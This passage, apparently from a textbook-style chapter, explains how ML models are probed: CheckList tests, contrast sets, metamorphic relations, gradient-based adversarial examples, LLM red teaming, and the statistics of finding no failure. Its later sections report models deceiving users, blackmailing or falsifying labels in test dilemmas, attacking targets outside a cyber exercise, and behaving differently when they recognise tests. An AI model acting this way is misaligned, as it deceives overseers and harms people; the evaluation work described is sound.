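Probing also helps a developer locate a model's faults. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, object that a single overall score makes it hard to see where a model fails and how to fix it. If the pneumonia model gets all 50 images from one machine wrong, its developer has a specific fault to repair, which an overall error rate of 5% would not reveal.

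Probing can also expose shortcuts that raise a model's score on ordinary held-out data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the answer is yes, in either the training set or the test set, so a model can score well by treating those words as a sign that the answer is no.

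Some models also face people who choose inputs to make them fail. Spammers reword a message until it gets past the filter, so the filter's error rate on last month's mail may be far lower than its error rate on next month's. Dynabench, a project that asks people to find questions a model gets wrong, abandoned random test sets. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, think that was a mistake. But they accept the complaints behind it, that models soon reach the top scores on ordinary benchmarks and that experts can still easily find simple cases the models get wrong.

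The methods of probing differ mainly in how much of the search a person does by hand.

| Method | Who decides what to look for | What the tester needs from the model | What the test produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tests | A person who suspects a weakness | Its answers | A failure rate for each behaviour tested |
| Metamorphic tests | A person who knows how certain answers should be related | Its answers | Groups of inputs whose answers conflict |
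| Gradient search | A person limits the size of the change, and a program finds the change | Its parameters | An altered input that the model gets wrong |
| Red teaming | People or AI agents, who adapt as they go | A way to interact with it | Records of misbehaviour, often with scores |

### Tests written by hand

Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method adapts a practice from software engineering. The tester makes a grid with a row for each capability the model should have, such as handling negation or names, and a column for each of three types of test. For a model that judges whether a comment is positive, negative or neutral, the three types work as follows.

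A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food." The tester turns the sentence into a template, with lists of alternatives for "didn't", "love" and "food", and a program generates every combination. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline shouldn't make the model's score more positive. The last two types need no labels because the tester only compares the model's answers before and after the change.

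In late 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three models failed 90% to 100% of the time. Replacing a place name changed 20.8% of the Google model's answers, and adding an insult made its score more positive in 34.6% of cases.

They also tested a version of BERT trained on film reviews. It was 91.5% accurate on held-out sentences that contained a negation, but failed on 84.8% of sentences built from a template that put the negation at the end. Both figures can be correct because they describe different sentences, and customers may rarely write sentences like those in the template.

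CheckList also helped people who already tested their models carefully. The Microsoft team spent about five hours with it, ran about 20 new tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a separate experiment, 18 language technology practitioners each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those with the list of capabilities and the templates found 6.2 significant bugs on average, compared with 2.2 for those working unaided. Each group had only six people, and they rated the severity of the bugs they found, but an outsider's ratings gave nearly the same totals.

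Researchers have since adapted CheckList to other models. *Beyond Value* (2022) applies it to control agents that plan ahead, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) applies software testing to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can design a more targeted test. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were predicting that one sentence implied another whenever the first contained all the words of the second. This rule gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge," but the wrong answer when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge." In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it, so training did little to discourage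 this shortcut.

Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half, which makes HANS close to what Popper called a crucial test. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, and all four did well on its ordinary test set. On HANS they were nearly always right where the shortcut was right, but mostly scored below 10% where it was wrong. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models weren't merely confused by unusual sentences.

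BERT got none of the pairs right when the subject and object had changed places. But it got 39% of another kind of pair right, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", so the results don't show that it followed the shortcut everywhere.

*UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for discovering shortcuts and checking that they affect a model's answers. Its results show that the problem persists under ordinary training. BERT scored about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds of HANS pairs where the shortcut fails. The corrective training method with the best overall score for BERT raised these figures to about 55%, 19% and 35%.

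Gardner and colleagues start from real test examples instead of templates. They change an example just enough to change the correct answer, and call the resulting group of examples a contrast set. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks. If the phrase is instead "with great urgency", it describes how they demanded the talks. A program that analyses grammar should connect the phrase to "talks" in the first version and to "demanded" in the second.

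In formal terms, a contrast set C(x) is a sample of the inputs x′ within a small distance of the original, each with its right answer y′:

C(x) ⊂ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

In practice, experts judge the distance d by eye. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets the original and every altered version right.

The grammar program was right about 64.7% of the original ambiguous phrases and 46.0% of the altered ones, but it got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. If its successes on the two versions were unrelated, it would have got both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460). The lower figure suggests that it often made the same connection in both versions, regardless of the wording. The program had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, where such phrases are a small part of the test.

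Gardner and colleagues altered test examples from ten datasets to make contrast sets, and the models did worse on all ten, by 5 to 26 points. The altered examples might have been harder, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets. On film reviews their accuracy hardly changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%, while BERT's fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On one reading task, however, the researchers' own scores also fell by 7 points. Most examples took one to three minutes to alter. The researchers recommend altering examples without looking at any model's answers, because looking would tailor the examples to that model's mistakes.

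### Edited X-rays

Image-generating models now let testers make similar changes to medical images. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so in one large collection of X-rays only 1% of the images showed a drain without a collapsed lung. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs could score well by detecting drains instead, and the test set had only 16 images that could reveal this.

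Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) made 628 more such images in *RadEdit*. Their editor takes one outline of the area to change and another of the area to keep, so they could remove the collapsed lung and leave the drain in place. The detector was 93.3% accurate on the ordinary test set and 17.9% accurate on the edited images.

The editing itself might have caused the errors, so the researchers tried a second detector, which had learned to outline both the lung problem and the drain. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so the drain probably caused most of the first detector's failures. However, *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) reports that readers who didn't know which editor had made an image judged 82.1% of RadEdit's edits valid, compared with 93.3% for a newer editor. Faulty edits at RadEdit's rate would be too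 few to explain failures on 82% of images, but they could easily explain failures on 15%.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) address almost exactly the pneumonia developer's problem in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained a generator on chest X-rays from two manufacturers' scanners. It takes a patient's X-ray from one manufacturer's scanner and produces a version that looks as if it came from the other's. They then trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on images from one manufacturer, and compared the change in their performance on generated images with the change on real images from the other manufacturer.

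The two changes had a correlation of 0.93. Simple alterations such as brightening or blurring were much less informative, and the best of them, sharpening, reached only 0.30. But nine classifiers were moved to a machine on which performance generally fell, and nine to one on which it generally rose, so a test that only distinguished these two moves would already produce a high correlation.

Rank correlation, which checks whether two measures put each pair of classifiers in the same order, better shows what the generated images add. Of the 153 pairs, 81 contain one classifier from each group. A test that ordered those 81 correctly and the rest at random would score about 81/153 ≈ 0.53, and the generated images scored 0.49. The experiment therefore supports using the images to predict whether a change of scanner will help or hurt, but not to choose between two classifiers under the same change.

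The generator doesn't need diagnoses, but it does need a supply of images from the scanner in question.

### Relations between answers

CheckList's invariance and directional tests belong to an older family called metamorphic tests. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces them to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, who wanted to test programs whose outputs nobody could check directly. The tester states a metamorphic relation, a rule for how outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a given way. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of 3,847 can still check that a program gives the same square for −3,847.

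Suppose a hospital has 2,000 X-rays that no radiologist has labelled. Darkening an image slightly doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia, so the classifier should give the same answer for each image and its darkened copy. If it gives different answers for 240 of the 2,000 pairs, or 12%, then at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. It follows that

error rate on originals + error rate on darkened copies ≥ 12%

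If earlier held-out testing put the error rate on such originals at 5%, the rate on the darkened copies must be at least about 7%. The hospital has learned this without knowing any patient's diagnosis. A low number of conflicts would be much less informative, because a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would never produce any.

A well-chosen relation would reveal the classifier's failure on images from the portable scanner. If 100 patients had X-rays on both the portable scanner and a fixed one within an hour, the classifier should give the same answer for both of a patient's images. Because it gets all the portable images wrong and about 95% of the fixed ones right, it would give conflicting answers for about 95 patients.

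The relations can also encode medical knowledge. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) tested three models that predict heart disease on 61 held-out patients. The models' AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.90. One relation concerned ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace that suggests poor blood supply. Greater ST depression shouldn't lower the predicted risk, but it did for 77% to 87% of patients.

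Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can rank patients well while contradicting medical guidelines. More likely, the labels in their copy of the data were reversed, so the models were predicting good health. In one model, higher cholesterol also lowered the predicted risk. In the study's data, 54.5% of patients are labelled as having heart disease, whereas in the original data about 46% had it and 54% didn't. If the labels were reversed, the metamorphic test revealed a serious mistake that held-out testing could not have revealed, because the training and test labels would both be reversed.

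The relation itself can be wrong. Wu and colleagues also required the prediction to stay almost the same when a patient's recorded sex was changed. But sex is a risk factor for heart disease, so a model that breaks this rule may be correct. They plan to have doctors review each relation before using it in a larger study of intensive care models.

Language makes relations harder to state precisely. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them in about 560,000 tests of three language models, including GPT-4. One relation is that rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Terragni reports that the models broke the relations in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for a single relation.

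The researchers examined 937 of these violations by hand, and only about 62% were real failures. In the rest, for example, the rewording had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. If the examined cases were typical, the true failure rate was about 11% (0.18 × 0.62). Despite the false alarms, a team can easily rerun the tests after every change to a model to see whether the violation rate rises.

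*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) extends the approach to robots whose controllers take camera images and written instructions.

### Searching with the model's own gradients

A radiographer might think of darkening an image, but not of changing each of 50,000 pixels by its own tiny amount. A program can find such a change by adapting the method that trained the model. The search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

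maximise J(θ, x + δ, y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here J is the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the image, y its correct label and δ the change to the image. The limit ε keeps each pixel close to its original value, so the correct label stays the same.

A linear model with four pixels shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies the pixel values 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 by the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and answers "pneumonia" if the sum is positive:

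0.30 − 0.06 + 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.22

The patient does have pneumonia, so the search tries to lower the sum. With ε = 0.1, the most damaging change lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. The pixels become 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and the sum becomes

0.25 − 0.09 + 0.08 − 0.16 = 0.08

The sum has fallen by 0.14, which is ε times the total size of the weights. For n pixels whose weights have an average size m, the fall is ε · m · n, so it grows with the number of pixels even if ε stays the same.

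Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), every weight has a size of 0.01, and ε is 0.004, about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The sum can fall by 0.004 × 0.01 × 50,176 ≈ 2.0, enough to turn a confident 1.5 into −0.5. If the program instead raised or lowered each pixel by ε at random, the effects would mostly cancel. The typical change in the sum would be 0.004 × 0.01 × √50,176 ≈ 0.009, more than 200 times smaller, so testing with random noise would almost certainly miss the problem.

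*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a test of a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Altering the digits to mislead the model raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still easily read digits altered this much.

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but the same calculation that guides training can find how the loss would respond if each pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change form the gradient, written ∇ₓJ. The gradient-sign step moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

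x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This takes about as much computation as one training step on that image. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to alter an image too slightly for people to see, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, then labeled the image differently.

The gradient is only accurate near the original image, so one large step may continue in a direction that has stopped helping. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates on ImageNet photographs that varied only from about 63% to 69% after a single step, although the limit on the change ranged from 2 to 32 brightness levels.

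The iterated form, usually called projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Suppose the limit ε is 8 brightness levels and the step size α is 2. A pixel that starts at 100 might move to 102, 104, 106 and 108. If the next step takes it to 110, the projection P moves it back to 108. P also keeps every pixel within the valid range of 0 to 255. Because the direction can change at each step, the search can follow a curved path that a single step would miss. The search may still fail to find the most damaging change.

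Developers can train on the altered images to make a model more resistant to them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the model's parameters to lower that worst loss. In an earlier experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on images altered in a single step cut a digit classifier's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

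Researchers disagree about why these small changes work. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it examined were less linear in the direction of the gradient-sign step than in random directions, which contradicts that explanation. The search is useful to a tester whichever explanation is right.

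Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, which a hospital buying a classifier may not have. But images altered to cause errors in one model often cause errors in another, so the hospital could find such images using a similar model and test them on the one it is buying. Developers can also use sensitivity to small changes to choose test cases. In *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*, Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2025) pick out the training images that small changes affect most easily and use them as an early warning of weaknesses.

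### Red teams and automated auditors

A pneumonia classifier gives one of two answers, but a chatbot can write almost anything, and an AI agent can also run programs and change files. Misbehaviour may appear only after a long series of exchanges. Red teams therefore interact with the system and choose each move based on its last response. Human red teams can use expertise and imagination, but they are slow, and two teams may try very different things.

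Petri, a tool the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, uses language models for much of this work. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes how one model, the auditor, makes up a scenario and holds a conversation with the model under test, called the target. The auditor also simulates any tools the target tries to use. If the target asks to open a file, for example, the auditor writes the file's contents. Another model, the judge, then reads and scores the transcript.

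A researcher still chooses the hypothesis by writing a seed, a short instruction that describes the behaviour to look for. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses one seed for each kind of failure and tells the auditor to invent a new scenario each time. In the seed for harmful requests, the auditor disguises a clearly harmful request, and the judge scores the target's response from 1 to 10. A clear refusal gets 1, meaningful partial help gets 5 to 7, and concrete, usable help gets 8 or more.

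The judge scores the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation, so a longer conversation gives the target more chances to get a bad score. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was both auditor and judge. If that model doesn't recognise some kind of harm, it may fail both to test for that harm and to detect it.

In Petri's first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models. Some models deceived users or helped with harmful requests. Some also tried to report a company for conduct that the scenario made clear was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Few people would have thought to include that case in a fixed list of questions.

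An invented scenario may contain contradictions or other signs that it is a test, and a model may behave differently if it detects them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reduces this problem by starting from records of real coding sessions. The auditor takes over partway through, so the files and earlier conversation are genuine. Researchers don't need to find a case where an agent has already gone wrong, because the sessions are public ones with no known misbehaviour.

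Giving an auditor more realistic material doesn't always help it elicit misbehaviour. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers gave Petri's auditor a real codebase to build its scenarios around, and in some cases the target misbehaved less. Giving the auditor records of the target's past behaviour had no convincing benefit either. Two teams could audit the same model for the same fault and report different amounts of it because they gave their auditors different files.

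## What does it show when probing finds no failure?

Suppose the pneumonia developer retrains the classifier to fix its problem with the portable scanner. The radiographer then draws 50 new images at random from that scanner's records, and the classifier gets all 50 right. This is a null result, meaning that a test or search found no failure. How much it shows depends on how likely the radiographer was to see a failure if the problem remained. This probability is easy to calculate for random images but much harder to calculate for a search.

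### No failures in random trials

If the classifier fails on a fraction p of the scanner's images, it gets one random image right with probability 1 − p, and n independent images all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% confidence bound, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

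p ≈ 3/n

If n random trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The radiographer found no failures in 50 images, which gives a bound of about 6%. The classifier clearly no longer misreads every portable image, but its error rate on them could still be slightly above its usual 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 images with no failures.

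*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of language models. The public benchmark AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests. If these requests count as independent random trials and a model refuses all of them, its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

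A model within that bound could still do a good deal of harm. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would pass all 520 trials with probability 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.59. Bringing that probability below 5% takes 2,995 trials.

Like severity, a 95% confidence bound doesn't give the probability that a model is sound. To calculate how far a clean result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares a bad model with an acceptable one and updates the odds between them:

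new odds of a bad model = old odds × P(clean result | bad) / P(clean result | acceptable)

Suppose the bad model fails once in 1,000 requests and the acceptable one half as often. The bad model then has a 59% chance of passing 520 trials without a failure, and the acceptable one has a 77% chance, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is bad by only 0.77. Someone who started at 50% would now put the probability that it is bad at about 44%. If the two failure rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower the probability to about 7%.

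The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is bad. This regulator should approve the model only if the odds of its being bad fall to 1 in 100. The table gives the number of clean trials needed, again assuming that an acceptable model fails half as often as a bad one.

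| Failure rate of the bad model | To keep its chance of passing below 5% | To halve the odds | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |

Kaur uses such figures to argue against people who dismiss clean benchmark results altogether. Kaur calculates that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single failure. The comparison is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure in 520 also counts in the model's favour. A bad model would average about five failures, and an acceptable one between two and three.

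Larger benchmarks become impractical for very rare failures. If a laboratory can run at most 100,000 trials, and a bad model fails less often than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds that the model is bad. Kaur concludes that laboratories should rely on other kinds of evidence for such failures.

### No failures in a search

The rule of three doesn't apply to the attempts in a search, because the tester didn't draw them at random. A red team could reword a request 500 ways and find no failure, even though the model has a weakness in how it handles uploaded files.

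Kaur's solution is to treat the whole search as one trial and ask how often it succeeds. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure finds a failure in a bad model, and q₀ the probability that it reports one in an acceptable model, perhaps because a judge raised a false alarm. If the procedure finds nothing in n independent repetitions, the odds of a bad model change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

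Suppose a red-team campaign finds a failure in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds none, the odds that the model is bad are multiplied by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so a 50% probability falls to 10%. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds, so the campaign provides log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. If a bad model failed on one random prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000, a tester would need about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to get as much evidence.

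If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both bad and acceptable models, a clean result would be equally unlikely for either kind, so it wouldn't change the odds. If the rates were 90% for bad models and 85% for acceptable ones, five clean campaigns would provide 2.92 bits of evidence in total, less than one campaign of the better kind. Papers on red teaming usually report how often an attack succeeds, but that figure alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A test that nearly all bad models fail may be severe in Mayo's sense, but passing it changes the odds much only if acceptable models pass fairly often.

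Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula. Measured values of q₁ and q₀ for a real procedure are missing. Kaur works at a security company, APIsec, but anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

### Positive controls and the number of trials

To measure q₁, a tester needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the weakness. The pneumonia developer still has the old classifier and could give it to ten radiographers without telling them about the portable scanner. If nine of them found the flaw, the estimate of q₁ would be 90%, but with only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, with q₀ still at 10%, a clean search would provide only about 1 bit of evidence.

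According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their procedures catch them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires models known to be acceptable. A tester who can't measure it can assume a pessimistic value. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is at most 30%, a clean campaign provides at least 2.8 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable.

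A positive control can also make a procedure look better than it is, because a weakness that a developer plants may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Testers can also overstate their evidence by counting each attempt as a separate trial. An expert who sends a chatbot 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed, and without notes from the first.

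Even separate campaigns may have the same blind spot. Suppose a team's methods always expose nine in ten bad models and never expose the tenth, because its weakness is somewhere the team doesn't look. The first clean campaign is evidence that a model is acceptable, but repeating it adds no further evidence. If each campaign instead had an independent 90% chance of exposing any bad model, and a 10% chance of a false alarm on an acceptable one, three clean campaigns would divide the odds that the model is bad by 729. A tester who had measured only the overall success rate on positive controls couldn't tell these two cases apart.

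Fixed lists of prompts have a similar problem, because their writers often produce many variants of the same request. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the average size of a group of similar cases and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. With groups of 25, the bound rises to about 2%. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

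Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model as an example of unclear counting. For four of 328 prompts, the model gave an answer that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per answer matters more to users, who see individual answers, but readers cannot calculate it from the published figures.

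AdvBench's prompts are also not a random sample of what users ask, so the bound may not hold for real use. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

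### Weak searches

Developers of image classifiers have repeatedly concluded that a model was robust when their search was too weak to find its failures. The four-pixel classifier from the discussion of gradient search shows how this happens. Its pixels were 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and its weights were 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. The weighted sum was 0.22, and a positive sum meant "pneumonia".

Suppose its developer adds a defence that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the multiplication. Changing a pixel from 0.60 to 0.61 now has no effect on the sum, so the gradient is zero. The gradient-sign step depends on the gradient for its direction, so it leaves the image as it was and finds no failure. But an attacker can ignore the rounding while calculating the gradient and then test the altered image on the real, defended model. If each pixel can change by 0.2, the pixels become 0.4,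 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and the sum is

0.20 − 0.12 + 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.06

The classifier now misses the pneumonia. Rounding stopped one method of search from working without making the classifier any safer.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found this problem in seven of nine defences from a leading conference. They fully defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more published defences. The developers had tried to design attacks specifically against their own defences, but those attacks weren't strong enough.

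Athalye and colleagues suggested some simple checks on the search. If a tester removes the limit on how much the image may change, the attack should succeed every time, since it could replace the whole image. An attack that takes many small steps should work at least as well as one that takes a single large step. An attack that uses the model's parameters should do at least as well as one that doesn't. If any of these checks fails, the tester has probably found a fault in the search. These checks work much like positive controls, and testers can run them on the model they are judging.

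Researchers now often start with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks released in 2020, one of which needs no gradients. Passing it is not enough to show that a new kind of defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a convincing evaluation needs attackers who know how the defence works, adapt to it and have plenty of computing power. Attacks that met this standard defeated 12 recent defences for language models, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of them in their original evaluations.

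### Training on cases like the test

Finding no failure is also weak evidence if the developer trained the model on similar cases, because the training may have taught the model little beyond how to pass the test.

Anthropic tested how its models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas, where the model could achieve a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained it further on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate to 15%. Training on answers that also reasoned about the ethics of the situation lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

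But the training on similar dilemmas did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

A set of 20 dilemmas would reveal at least one failure about 99% of the time if the model's failure rate were 22%, but only about 18% of the time if the rate were 1%. If the model's behaviour elsewhere had not changed, the test would have lost most of its power to detect the problem.

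Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on data that looked quite different from the test. In these examples a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. With about a twenty-eighth as much data, the model matched the best result from training on dilemmas like those in the test, and it did better on a broader assessment. Its low score on the dilemmas was also better evidence, because it hadn't been trained on anything closely resembling them.

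Training directly on a failure can still be sensible when the failure is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a particular trick for getting round a model's refusals. Likewise, the pneumonia developer was right to train on images from the portable scanner. The radiographer's 50 clean images show that this repair worked, but not whether the model fails on other scanners the developer never checked.

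As a precaution, developers can keep some attackers out of training, much as they keep back a test set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes tests in which AI attackers tried to get harmful answers. A held-out attacker, which had produced none of the training data, wrote half the prompts in each fixed set. In longer conversations, all the attackers were held out and differed considerably from those used in training. OpenAI reports improvements in both settings, which is better evidence of general resistance than success against familiar attackers.

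### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may behave better when it does.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the evaluation group Apollo Research spent three days testing it for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm false labels would do, GPT-6 Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate under those instructions is about 0.015%.

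Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Across Apollo's tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher setting.

If half of the 20,000 runs had been worthless because the model recognised the test, the bound would only have doubled, to 0.03%. The bigger problem is that a model can recognise a test without writing this down, so the tester doesn't know how many runs were affected. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible during training. Kaur adds that if a model adopts one policy whenever it detects a test, every result depends on that policy, and more runs of the same kind can't reveal what the model would do when it doesn't detect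 one.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this finding from OpenAI's system card and expects later models to recognise tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes further than the finding. A model's mention of testing doesn't prove that recognising the test changed its behaviour. Testers could learn more by making the same task look more or less like a test and measuring whether the failure rate changes.

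Failures can also be harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it may be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the tests overstate the danger to real ones. The institute had not yet determined whether this was the case, and noted that models from other developers had wrongly described real environments as simulated before going out of bounds.

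After publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Proving that no failure exists

Formal certification replaces the search with a proof that no input within stated limits can make the model fail. For the four-pixel classifier without rounding, the proof takes one line. The sizes of the weights add up to 1.4, so changing every pixel by at most ε can lower the sum by at most 1.4ε. The sum starts at 0.22 and therefore stays positive as long as

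ε < 0.22 / 1.4 ≈ 0.157

A stronger attack can't overturn this, because the calculation covers every possible change at once.

A program can calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in a neural network could take, one layer at a time. This is fast, but the ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the program treats the units as if they varied independently and gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, so the program may fail to certify an image even when no small change could alter its classification. A failed certification therefore doesn't show that an adversarial example exists.

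Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. In many networks, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 100 such units could produce about 10³⁰. Programs can rule out many cases at once, but large networks are still very difficult to check in the worst case.

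Small networks are easier to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 internal units. The inputs were quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers could write requirements that covered whole ranges of values. One requirement was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" had to stay below a certain limit whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Nobody can describe pneumonia as ranges of pixel values, so certificates for image classifiers usually cover only small changes to particular images.

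Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and lets the classifier vote. If a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability p, the vote can't change for any alteration shorter than

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching position on a bell curve. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

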